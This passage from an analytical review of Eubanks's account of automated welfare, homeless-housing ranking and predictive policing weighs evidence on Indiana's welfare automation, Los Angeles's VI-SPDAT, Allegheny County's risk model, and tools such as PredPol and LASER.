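"Automated" equals 1 for a county in the months after it joined the system and 0 otherwise. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as a poorer county always having more recipients, and the month effect accounts for anything that affects all counties at once. The controls cover population and its make-up by age, sex and race. The coefficient β is roughly the percentage change in enrolment that came with the new system.

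The method assumes that the two groups of counties would have followed similar paths without the change. The automated counties were poorer and more rural, but food stamp enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years, through several recessions. Wu and Meyer left out Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, and Lake County, near Chicago, because they were too large and urban to be good comparisons.

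The table gives Wu and Meyer's estimates of the change in the number of people enrolled, relative to the counties without the system.

| Programme | One year after rollout | Average over three years | Six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps (SNAP) | −15% | −10% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| Cash aid (TANF) | −24% | −19% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −3% | −2% |

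The Medicaid result is the least certain. Counties joined the system in regional groups, so neighbouring counties may not be independent cases. When Wu and Meyer allowed for this, the short-run estimates for food stamps and cash aid remained statistically significant, though at a weaker level, but the Medicaid estimate did not.

The recession and the floods do not seem to explain the gap. Unemployment followed similar paths in both groups of counties, and leaving out the 26 counties with severe flooding made little difference. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed, but disability and old-age payments for poor people, known as SSI, fell by 2 to 3 percent. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers used to tell people about other programmes at meetings, and that this stopped when the meetings ended.

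The difference in enrolment losses across the three programmes fits how often each required people to complete paperwork. Families on cash aid had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year. To check whether cash aid fell most simply because its recipients were worse off, Wu and Meyer looked at 31,500 people who were on all three programmes before the rollout. Among them, cash aid enrolment fell by about 10 percent, food stamps by 4.5 percent and Medicaid by less than 1 percent.

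### Who lost benefits

Economists have long argued that burdensome applications may do some good by discouraging people who need help less. Wu and Meyer found this effect among new applicants. People who joined the food stamp programme after automation had earlier incomes 8.9 percent lower than expected without it, which means that the system had put off or refused people who were somewhat better off.

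Among people already receiving food stamps, the effect was the reverse. Those who left the programme in the automated counties had incomes 7.9 percent lower than expected, were more likely to live with a disabled person, and had been on food stamps for longer. Wu and Meyer explain that two kinds of people fail to get through the paperwork, those with little to gain and those least able to cope with it. The first kind are more common among new applicants and the second among long-term recipients. Enrolment also fell further in counties with higher poverty, by about 8 more percentage points for food stamps and 14 for cash aid.

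These findings support Eubanks's claim that the system drove away people it was meant to serve, most clearly at renewal. But not everyone who lost out may have been eligible, as the fall in overpayments suggests that some of the better-off people who stayed away would not have qualified. "Better-off" is relative here, since nearly everyone in the group was poor.

The evidence that Indiana's automation harmed poor people is much stronger than the evidence of a racial disparity, which is thin. The automated counties were about 93 percent white and 4 percent Black, and the two counties with the largest Black shares, Marion and Lake, never joined the system. Before the rollout, 17.3 percent of people leaving food stamps in the affected counties were non-white, and automation raised that share by about 0.6 percentage points. Wu and Meyer found no clear change of this kind for cash aid or Medicaid,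 and no significantly larger losses in counties with more non-white residents. The small food stamp gap is not adjusted for need, so it may exist because the people pushed out were poorer.

### Automation, privatisation, understaffing or policy?

Indiana made several changes at once in the same 59 counties: phone and online contact, the task queue, central scanning, private call centres and less tolerance for missing paperwork. Wu and Meyer estimate the combined effect of these changes, so their results can't show how much harm each one caused, though other evidence narrows the possibilities.

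Moving staff to a private employer is unlikely to have reduced enrolment on its own. The contract first required IBM to help process cases in all 92 counties under the old procedures, and state employees began moving to the company in March 2007, months before the new system went live anywhere. If the change of employer were enough to reduce enrolment, it should also have fallen in the 33 counties that were not automated, but food stamp enrolment there kept pace with counties across the border in neighbouring states. The contract may still have mattered in the automated counties, where penalties for lateness gave staff a reason to close cases quickly.

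Understaffing made things worse. The call centres could not keep up, and many operators had too little training. Food stamp enrolment in the automated counties began to recover before the contract ended, around the time of the corrective plan, under which IBM added staff. But a staff shortage caused by the recession cannot fully explain the problems, because in the first 12 counties the share of residents on food stamps fell by 10 percent within six months of the October 2007 launch, before the worst of the downturn.

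Under state policy, the FSSA treated a missing page as a failure to cooperate, and it defended its right to do so in court. It could instead have called the applicant or searched the scanned files. Procedural denials don't require software or a private contractor. As Simon described, Massachusetts cut people off over missing documents in 1979 with paper files and its own staff. But Indiana's new workflow created many more chances for a document to go missing, and removed the caseworker who might have noticed.

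The hybrid system comes closest to testing that last point, because it brought back local caseworkers but kept much of the technology. Enrolment in food stamps and cash aid eventually returned to about the level expected without automation, which suggests that computerised files were not the main problem. The test is rough. Cash aid has time limits, so most people on it in 2007 would have left within a few years anyway. The state also spent heavily on extra offices and staff, so some of the recovery may be due to having more people to do the work.

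## How are homeless people ranked for housing, and what does the ranking change?

Medicaid and food stamps have no fixed number of places, so Indiana could reverse a wrongful denial without taking anything from someone else. But Los Angeles has far fewer homes for homeless people than people who qualify for them, so officials have to decide who goes first.

For decades, American cities mostly allocated housing to homeless people first come, first served or by something close to a lottery, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). The Hilton Foundation (2015) reported that housing projects filled vacancies in order of application or from among their own clients, so a person's chances depended heavily on which agency they knew. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) began requiring places that receive its homelessness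 grants to assess everyone in the same way and put the most vulnerable first. Home for Good, a partnership between a charity and the local chamber of commerce, launched the Los Angeles version of this system in the Skid Row neighbourhood in 2013, pledging to house 100 of the area's most vulnerable people in 100 days.

### From the questionnaire to a lease

Eubanks describes the process in *High-Tech Homelessness* (American Scientist, 2018), an excerpt from her book. An outreach or shelter worker asks a homeless person to take the VI-SPDAT. The person first signs a consent form, valid for seven years, which mentions sharing information with service providers. Only people who ask for the full privacy notice learn that 168 organisations may receive their information. The worker records the person's Social Security number, immigration status and where they are at different times of day, and asks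 to take a photograph.

The questions cover sexual assault, mental health and drug use. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) lists others, such as whether the person owes money, shares needles, or has been beaten up recently. Answers that suggest danger or distress can raise the score. For example, four or more ambulance rides in six months add one point. The software adds up the points, to a maximum of 17, and the total determines what kind of help the person can be considered for.

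| Score | Type of help |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | No housing help |
| 4–7 | Rapid rehousing: a rent subsidy for a limited time, with some casework |
| 8–17 | Permanent supportive housing: a lasting subsidised home with support services |

Housing providers enter their vacancies in the same database. For each one, staff known as matchers look for the highest-scoring person who meets the building's rules, such as being a veteran or over a certain age. Evelin Montoya, a matcher at the nonprofit The People Concern, told The Markup that she starts with the people who score 17, 16 and 15. Someone with an 8 passes the official threshold for permanent supportive housing but may therefore never get near the front of the queue.

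A person who is matched with housing may still not get it. A caseworker has about three weeks to help them collect a birth certificate, photo ID, proof of income and other papers. The city's housing authority then interviews the applicant and can reject them, in which case the system searches for someone else. Vouchers also expire after six months, and the person has to start again.

### Who got a home

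Eubanks describes Gary Boatwright, who took the survey three times and never got a home. Admitting to drug use or other risky behaviour could raise a person's score, but it also put the admission in a database that many organisations shared. Some people suspected that the authorities wanted the data to prosecute them. Police could request certain identifying details, though *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor*, a review in Pacific Standard, points out that Eubanks gives no example of officers exploiting survey answers.

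Saying too little on the survey was also risky. Chantel Jones, who lived in a Skid Row shelter, scored too low for housing, and her case manager could not tell her why. The Markup found that the agency in charge, the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), told staff "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS", so that people would not feel like numbers. A couple of years later, Jones took the survey again with a case manager she trusted and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score went up, and about a year later she moved into a studio apartment. Some case managers also raised scores by exaggerating on purpose, and Montoya said a few were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17".

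Between 2014 and 2017 the system surveyed 31,124 people and matched 9,627 of them, or 31 percent, with housing or something related to it. A match could be an apartment or just a few hundred dollars towards a deposit, and Eubanks writes that nobody could know how many of the 9,627 had a place to live. She puts the matches at 17 percent of the county's homeless population, but this divides three years of matches by the 57,794 people who were homeless at the time of the 2017 count. Her estimate of how many people the surveys missed implies a share of about 11 to 15 percent.

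LAHSA now reports more placements in permanent housing, with 27,994 across the Los Angeles region in 2024. Its earlier data included people who had found a home by themselves, so the ranking may account for only some of these placements. More recently, moves from temporary to permanent housing fell by 36 percent in a year (Quintana, 2026, *2026 Homeless Count*). Homelessness rose by 1.2 percent in the county and 3.4 percent in the city after two years of decline (*LACo Homelessness Census Shows Increase of Unhoused Persons*, 2026). The number of people living outdoors in Los Angeles rose by 7.9 percent (Schrank, Gerda and Cramer, 2026, *LA homelessness rose in 2026, official count shows*). In June 2026 HUD announced that it would immediately suspend all its funding to LAHSA and the regional homelessness system.

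### One hundred people and ten homes

Suppose 100 people need a home and ten homes are free. Twenty of the 100 will end up in jail or hospital within a year if they stay homeless, but nobody knows which twenty. A lottery would give homes to about two of them. A scoring system that predicted perfectly would give all ten homes to people in that group. Either way, 90 people stay homeless, including at least ten of those twenty.

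When ten homes are available, a better score changes which ten people get them, and this can matter a lot. A lottery would need about 50 homes to reach ten people at high risk. But those 50 homes would also house 40 other people, and a better score can't house more people than there are homes. Ranking can increase the number of homes only indirectly, if it fills empty units faster or gives officials better evidence when they ask for money.

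Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, studied how ranking affects different groups when there are too few homes. In their model, policy-makers sort people into ranked categories and house everyone in the top category first, then the next, until the homes run out. Everyone in the category where the homes run out has an equal chance of getting one of those left. The model assumes a single round of allocation and no discrimination within a category, so any gap between groups comes from how many of their members are in each category.

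The size of the gap between men and women depends on how one measures it. Say the 100 people are 50 men and 50 women, and the ten homes go to the six men and four women with the highest scores. Then 12 percent of men and 8 percent of women get homes, a gap of 4 percentage points, and men are 50 percent more likely to get one. With 50 homes, 27 men and 23 women might be housed, a gap of 8 points, but men would be only 17 percent more likely to get a home. In this example, the gap in percentage points is smaller when homes are scarcer, but the relative gap is larger.

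Moon and Guha applied the model to shelter data from Toronto. They ranked families ahead of single adults and assumed there were enough homes for 5 percent of people. Refugees were more likely to be in families, so 5.5 percent of them got homes, against 4.4 percent of everyone else, an advantage of 26 percent. Giving families 70 percent of the homes and single adults 30 percent, instead of putting families strictly first, cut that advantage to 13 percent.

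They also write that such relative gaps can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink, but their equations support this only in special cases. Once there are too few homes even for the top category, further cuts reduce both groups' chances of getting housing by the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. That ratio is extreme only if one group is almost absent from the top category.

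A follow-up paper adds the accuracy of the score. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, assume two groups whose true risk follows bell curves of the same width, one centred higher than the other. When places are very scarce, they find approximately:

ln(D) ≈ t × ρ × Δ

D is the higher-risk group's chance of selection divided by the other group's. It grows with the product of three quantities: the cutoff score t, which rises as places become scarcer; the accuracy of the score ρ, on a scale from 0 to 1; and the difference in average risk between the groups, Δ. A more accurate score therefore widens the relative gap most when places are scarcest. In a simulation with room for 5 percent of people and a perfectly accurate score, the system selected 7.4 percent of the higher-risk group and 2.6 percent of the other. Halving ρ changed these figures to about 6.3 and 3.7 percent.

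The less accurate ranking treats the groups more equally by giving homes to people at lower risk. If the homes are meant for those in most danger, a good ranking should produce the wider gap. The gap is unfair if the score measures the wrong thing or is less accurate for one group. Moon and colleagues tested their formula on child-welfare notes and cancer records, not on housing. They suggest agencies could put people with similar scores in one band and draw lots within it, or increase the supply.

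Both papers support Eubanks's view that better sorting cannot make up for a housing shortage. She also makes a political claim, that ranking hides the shortage. She fears that a scale of vulnerability will lead middle-class people to think that those truly in need are getting help, and that anyone still on the street is unmanageable or criminal. Neither paper studies what voters or officials believe, so neither tests this claim.

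### What the questionnaire measured

The strongest evidence against the VI-SPDAT comes from CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a three-year project by researchers at two Los Angeles universities. They worked with homeless and formerly homeless people and service providers to define vulnerability as the risk of events such as jail, hospitalisation, a psychiatric hold or death. They then compared people's scores with county records and found that the tool predicted these events little better than random guessing.

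It was also biased. The Markup analysed more than 130,000 Los Angeles surveys and found that white people were more likely to get a score in the highest-priority group. These were the shares in 2021:

| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |

These figures are not adjusted for risk, so they could reflect differences in need, but the CESTTRR comparison makes that unlikely for adults. In that comparison, Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to suffer harm later. Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that the stigmatising questions may make Black people more reluctant to discuss their history with doctors or the police. If so, the risk of disclosing that history was a source of the bias.

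It is less clear that the lower scores led to fewer homes. A 2018 LAHSA report found that Black people were slightly overrepresented in permanent housing compared with their share of the homeless population, while Latino people were slightly underrepresented. But those figures also included people who found housing without a match, so they don't isolate the effect of the scores.

OrgCode, the consultancy that created the VI-SPDAT with Community Solutions, announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. It cited concerns about race and said communities were not using the survey as intended. The survey's author, Iain De Jong, told Coda Story that it was never designed to decide who gets housing. Yet OrgCode had also said that it wanted to help communities share limited resources more fairly. The two statements are compatible only if staff treated the score as one piece of information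 among several. Community Solutions had warned in 2016 that many staff did not, a problem it called "the Robot Trap".

Los Angeles was still using the tool in early 2023. It has since replaced the adult version with the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT, a 19-question survey described in *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026). The CESTTRR team kept the most useful of the old tool's 35 questions and weighted them to predict harm. On past data, this improved a measure of accuracy by 11 percent and also reduced the team's measure of bias, from 5.9 to 0.7 percent against Black clients and from 3.2 to 0.2 percent against Latino clients.

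But that data contains answers to the old questions, and the new wording may produce different answers. CESTTRR therefore recommends regular checks. It also advises staff not to give the survey at a first meeting, and officials not to set a cutoff below which people become ineligible for housing.

### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny County, which also scores families reported for child neglect, tried to rank people without the interview. Since August 2020, its Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) has used a predictive risk model based on records the county already holds. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) lists inputs including records from jails, courts, child welfare, health care and earlier homelessness services. The model does not use race. It originally estimated the chance of three events in the next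 year: a jail stay, a psychiatric hospital stay, and four or more emergency-room visits. The county combines the estimates into a score from 1 to 10.

A record of jail or psychiatric treatment moves a person up the list for housing, though such records usually count against people. People the county knows little about, such as newcomers, are at a disadvantage. For them, staff also use a short survey called Alt-AHA, and the higher of the two scores counts.

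Cheng and colleagues, who include Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the team that built the model, compared 6,542 assessments of single adults from before and after the switch from the VI-SPDAT to the AHA. On average, Black clients scored lower than white clients under the VI-SPDAT (7.5 against 8.4) but higher under the AHA (7.1 against 6.6). White clients were still more likely to enrol in a housing programme after the switch. Their enrolment rate rose from 17.6 to 23.3 percent, and the rate for Black clients rose from 14.5 to 19.5 percent. After adjusting for risk score and eligibility, Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the new tool had reduced the disparity. The comparison is less certain because the pandemic began shortly before the switch.

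The survey may explain part of this. Among people with only an AHA score, Black and white clients enrolled at similar rates. White clients were about twice as likely to take the Alt-AHA, largely because the county had less data on them. A second score could only help. Of the people who took it, 30.0 percent of white clients and 15.4 percent of Black clients enrolled. However, only 399 assessments used the survey, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as chronic homelessness and veteran status.

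The county commissioned an audit from the consultancy Eticas before launch. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020), the auditors found no large unexplained disadvantage by race, but they found that the model was slightly more likely to miss women at high risk, and veterans without children. The county promised to monitor both and gave veterans priority when scores were tied. Because the model was not yet in use, the audit could test its predictions but not what staff would do with them.

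In August 2025 Allegheny County updated the model and added a fourth outcome, whether the person would be homeless within a year. The county's Department of Human Services publishes how often each outcome happened to people with the top score of 10.

| Event within a year | Everyone assessed | People scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12% | 29% |
| Four or more emergency-room visits | 24% | 46% |
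| Jail booking | 16% | 39% |
| Homelessness | 32% | 58% |

Assigning ten homes by score would house about four people who would otherwise go to jail, compared with one or two in a lottery. It would still miss most people who go to jail, since only 22 percent of those later booked had scored 10.

The update also shows how much the choice of outcome to predict affects who gets a high score. The share of men among people scoring 10 rose from 62 to 76 percent, and the share of Black people from 46 to 50 percent. The county attributes the first change to men's higher risk of remaining homeless, 38 percent against 26 percent for women. Women, whom the auditors had said the model was more likely to miss, now make up a smaller share of people scoring 10.

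The earlier version predicted homelessness barely better than chance. Given one person who became homeless and one who did not, it scored the first higher 54 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the new version. The three original outcomes all cost the public money, which fits Eubanks's suspicion that such rankings work as a cost-benefit analysis and push aside people whose survival would cost more than it saves. Adding homelessness weakens that objection. But choosing which harms to count, and how much weight to give them, was a policy decision, and it moved homes from women to men.

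### Would another rule be fairer?

Defenders of coordinated entry point out that someone has to choose who gets housing. First come, first served favours people who hear about a vacancy early and can keep up with the paperwork, who may not be those in most danger. If providers choose, they can pick the easiest tenants or treat a home as a reward for good behaviour. Eubanks accepts that coordinated entry may reduce the bias of individual providers. Chris Ko, who designed the Los Angeles system, told her that it was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the city needed permanent sources of subsidy. The system had cost about $11 million, or $1,140 for each person matched, and Eubanks grants that one could easily call this money well spent.

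Gary Blasi, a lawyer for homeless people, told Eubanks that the system had drawn money and attention away from other parts of the problem. He called homelessness "a carpentry problem". The Pacific Standard reviewer took that remark as a reason to doubt her emphasis on software, since the housing shortage would exist however homes were allocated.

A common score also needs exceptions. Hazel Lopez of The People Concern told The Markup about a homeless person with terminal cancer who might not have scored highly because they had not been homeless for long. In such cases, staff appeal directly to LAHSA. These appeals correct some mistakes, but they also favour people with a persistent case manager.

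Defenders of ranking have the most trouble with the comparison to a lottery. Moon and Guha note that lotteries arguably offer a stronger form of procedural fairness, but that officials may find it unacceptable to ignore large differences in need. That is a good reason to rank people if the ranking can identify need, which the VI-SPDAT mostly failed to do in the CESTTRR team's test. A lottery among eligible people would have found those in danger about as well, without favouring white applicants or asking everyone about sexual assault and drug use. The case for ranking is stronger in Allegheny County, where the score does clearly better than chance.

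## How do policing tools and police access to welfare data fit the account?

Police have limited access to the database that ranks homeless people for housing in Los Angeles. Eubanks, who researched this access herself, calls coordinated entry a system of surveillance as well as a way of managing housing. She says much less about predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. It is not one of her three main cases, though she remarks in passing in the *Harper's* excerpt that automated systems control "which neighborhoods get policed". The evidence on policing software comes from other researchers, auditors and journalists. It bears on her argument because some of them have worked out when a feedback loop should and should not occur.

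### Skid Row and the homeless database

In 2006 the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) launched the Safer Cities Initiative in Skid Row. This "broken windows" programme relied on strict enforcement against minor offences to prevent serious ones. LAPD Architecture of Surveillance, a campaign website, describes Skid Row as the first target of a series of data-driven policing experiments. Three large shelters there also worked with the police and the city attorney on treatment programmes, so services and policing already had close ties.

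Coordinated entry added a database, and federal data standards allow service providers to give police certain details from it when an officer asks in person or by phone. The officer must be trying to identify or find a suspect, fugitive, material witness or missing person. The provider may disclose a name, address, date and place of birth, Social Security number and distinguishing physical features, but not the survey answers about drug use or sexual assault. In American Scientist, Eubanks points out that the request requires no warrant or review and need not concern an ongoing case.

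The word "fugitive" covers even homeless people with unpaid tickets. Sleeping in a park, leaving belongings on the pavement and urinating in a stairwell are all offences, and someone with nowhere to live can hardly avoid them. Most homeless people cannot pay the fine. The unpaid ticket becomes a warrant, which gives the police a reason to search the database.

The first half of this chain has good support. *Civilly Criminalizing Homelessness* (Rankin, 2021) argues that cities often punish homelessness through infractions and fines because criminal charges attract legal challenges. *New data shows the scale of the criminalization of homelessness* (Wang, 2025) reports that nearly a third of the people who are homeless on any given night are arrested every year. But Eubanks gives no case in which officers used the database to find someone with an unpaid ticket. Ernest Davis's review of her book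 in SIAM News (2018) lists a greater risk of arrest among the harms of such systems, but gives no figure for it.

Her evidence therefore shows that people were exposed to the police, but not yet that this exposure harmed them. Most of the people in the database had received no match in return. They could withdraw their consent, but the process was complicated and some of their data would stay in the system. Eubanks contrasts this with older surveillance, in which the police had to choose a target before they started watching.

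### Forecasting places: PredPol

PredPol, short for predictive policing, came from professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, who released it in 2011. According to The Markup (2021), they derived it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that a burglary, like an earthquake, makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block, and estimates a crime rate for each:

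expected rate = background rate + sum over past crimes in the box of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the number of further crimes that each recorded crime tends to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. With θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, five recorded crimes would add one more to the software's forecast, and the added risk would halve about every week. The model uses the type, place and time of past crimes, but no information about individuals and no data on race.

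The LAPD used PredPol for car theft and for burglary and theft from vehicles. Officers received maps of high-risk boxes for each 12-hour period and drove to them when they had no calls to answer, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). They went mainly to deter thieves by being seen.

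### Listing people: LASER and the Strategic Subject List

The LAPD also ran Operation LASER, which began in the Newton area in 2011 and spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas. The program had its own patrol zones and, more controversially, a list of people it called Chronic Offenders. Program materials compared removing these people from a neighbourhood to laser surgery on a tumour.

LASER ranked people by points that officials set by hand, much as the VI-SPDAT did. Under the rules from 2017, a person received 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years and 5 for each incident involving a gun. Each "quality police contact" added 1 point. A gang member on probation with two violent-crime arrests and three such contacts would score 23.

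The 12 people with the most points in each area went on that area's list. Analysts produced a bulletin on each person with their photograph, address, vehicles and recent police contacts. Officers could send the person a letter, check for outstanding warrants, check that the person was complying with parole, or knock on the door and offer information about services. The approved bulletin carried a warning that being on the list was not a reason to stop anyone. One area's bulletins nevertheless advised officers to stop the person, or in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

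Chicago's Strategic Subject List was a risk model that researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built to estimate the chance that someone would shoot or be shot in the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the last version's inputs, which included age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and how often the person had been the victim of a shooting or assault. Scores ran from 10 to 500, according to Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment*.

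The police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the offence, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. Someone who had been shot but never arrested received no score, because the department had no identification number for victims. The single score also did not distinguish likely victims from likely offenders, who need different things from the police.

Officers used the scores to refer people to social services and to choose candidates for tougher prosecution, and from 2015 they included the scores in arrest reports. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) describes a police commander's 2013 visit to the home of Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on an early list of about 400 people. The commander warned him not to commit any more crimes, though McDaniel had no violent record. Under the department's rules, someone who received such a warning could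 face harsher charges if later arrested.

### A simulation in Oakland

Lum and Isaac wanted to know how skewed police records would affect the output of PredPol's published algorithm. They chose drug crime in Oakland, California, because a national health survey measures drug use without relying on the police. They applied the survey's rates to a simulated population matching the city's to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland.

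Drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents were mostly poor and non-white. These two clusters had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on these records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people.

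That result did not involve a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduced the pattern already in the records. Lum and Isaac then added a loop by assuming that officers would record 20 percent more crime wherever the software sent them. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas and those for the rest of the city kept widening. Because the 20 percent was an assumption, the exercise shows what such a loop would do but does not show that Oakland had one.

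According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good objection to treating the Oakland figures as a description of PredPol in use. Lum responds in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that reports of other crimes can be skewed too, since some communities report a larger share of the crime they experience than others do.

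### When does the loop run away?

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled the loop mathematically, with crime records as coloured balls in an urn and one colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

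Suppose that districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but the police start with 20 recorded crimes in A and 10 in B. They therefore send an officer to A on two days out of three and to B on the third. A visit to either district has a 30 percent chance of turning up a crime. After 300 days, the officer has found 60 crimes in about 200 visits to A and 30 in about 100 visits to B. The records now show 80 crimes in A and 40 in B. A still seems to have twice as much crime as B, and the 90 new observations appear to confirm it.

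Chance shifts the split during any single run, but the starting records determine where it tends to settle. In this example, A ends up with two-thirds of the patrols on average, and B overtakes it in only about 3 percent of runs. On average, the false gap persists but doesn't grow. If the officer always went to the district with more records, as software that flags only the top-ranked areas would recommend, B would never get a visit.

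The loop runs away when crime rates differ and the records contain only what officers find. If a visit turns up a crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, but this can take a very long time. If A and B start with equal records, and leaving chance aside, B's records must grow about 2,000-fold (2^11 = 2,048) before B has twice as many as A. The drift is much faster if the crime rates are further apart or if old records expire, as they do in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two parts of Oakland with the most drug incidents, and let old records expire. Based on estimated drug use, the busier part should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

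Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose residents of A and B report crimes as often as a visiting officer would find them, and reports and discoveries count equally in the records. If A and B have equal crime, A's share of the records falls from 67 percent to about 55 percent in 300 days and keeps moving towards 50 percent. The table uses Ensign and colleagues' equations to calculate the long-run division of patrols in this example.

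| What enters the records | A and B have equal crime | B has twice as much crime |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' discoveries only | 67% to A on average | 100% to B |
| Discoveries and residents' reports, with equal weight | 50% to each | 73% to B |
| Residents' reports only | 50% to each | 67% to B, its true share |

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If A receives 90 percent of the patrols, the police should discard 90 percent of the crimes officers discover there, and only 10 percent of those they discover in B. In simulations, this brought the patrols into line with the true crime rates. The correction might not work if residents report crime at different rates in different places, because the reports would then be misleading too.

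The model leaves out deterrence. If a patrol prevents a burglary, the district it visits produces fewer records, which counteracts the feedback loop. PredPol in Los Angeles had some protection against a runaway loop because it relied mostly on victims' reports of theft and its patrols were supposed to deter crime. The danger is greatest for offences that are recorded mainly because an officer saw them, such as drug possession or sleeping on the pavement in Skid Row.

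### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence on arrests comes from a randomised trial in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013, which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler describe in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, chosen by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst. The choice between the two was assigned at random, and the officers did not know which had produced their map. The trial covered burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

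At average patrol levels, crime fell by 7.4 percent on the algorithm's days and by 3.5 percent on the analysts' days, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of day in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

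The number of arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's success in picking places with more crime, and compared arrests with the number of reported crimes:

| Division | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 7.0 | 5.6 |
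| Southwest | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant. So the algorithm did not lead officers to make more arrests for a given amount of crime, but there were still more arrests in the boxes it selected.

The trial tested a narrower question than the one in its title. It compared software with analysts who were already directing patrols, so it cannot show whether both sent officers to the wrong places. It counted arrests but not stops or searches. It also could not easily detect a feedback loop that builds up over months, because software days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions and added to the same crime records. Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders and directors of PredPol, and their paper discloses this conflict of interest.

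### Where the predictions fell

In a 2018 study described by The Markup, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the company's software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy. PredPol did not adopt it, and said it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

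The Markup's own analysis used 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties, which PredPol had left unsecured online. In 20 of these places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area. The same was true for Black residents in only four places and for Latino residents in seven. In 27 places, the most targeted areas contained a disproportionate share of low-income households.

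These gaps support a weaker version of Eubanks's claim about race and class, that such a tool directs police attention mainly at poor and non-white areas. They are not adjusted for how much crime each area had, so they do not show that the software exaggerated the risk in poor areas. It is less clear that police actually paid more attention to those areas, because in the eleven departments that gave The Markup arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with and without a prediction.

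Los Angeles officers often did little with the predictions. The Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general examined 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 and found that 74 percent lasted less than a minute. Most were probably cars driving past. The two boxes with the most visits contained police buildings. Officers discover few crimes on visits this brief, so the visits add little data to a feedback loop.

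The predictions were also rarely right, at least in Plainfield, New Jersey. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. It excluded any location that officers had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the crime (*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, 2023). A success rate below half a percent is less damning than it sounds, because any single block is unlikely to have a burglary on a given shift. It is also compatible with the Los Angeles trial, where the algorithm predicted about twice as much crime as the analysts did, since twice a very small chance is still small.

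### What auditors found in the lists

The inspector general's review of LASER found that the programme hardly followed its own rules. The database listed 637 people. Five of the eight areas the auditors visited had picked people on informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all. Among the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 percent had one violent-crime arrest or none, and about half had no gun-related arrest.

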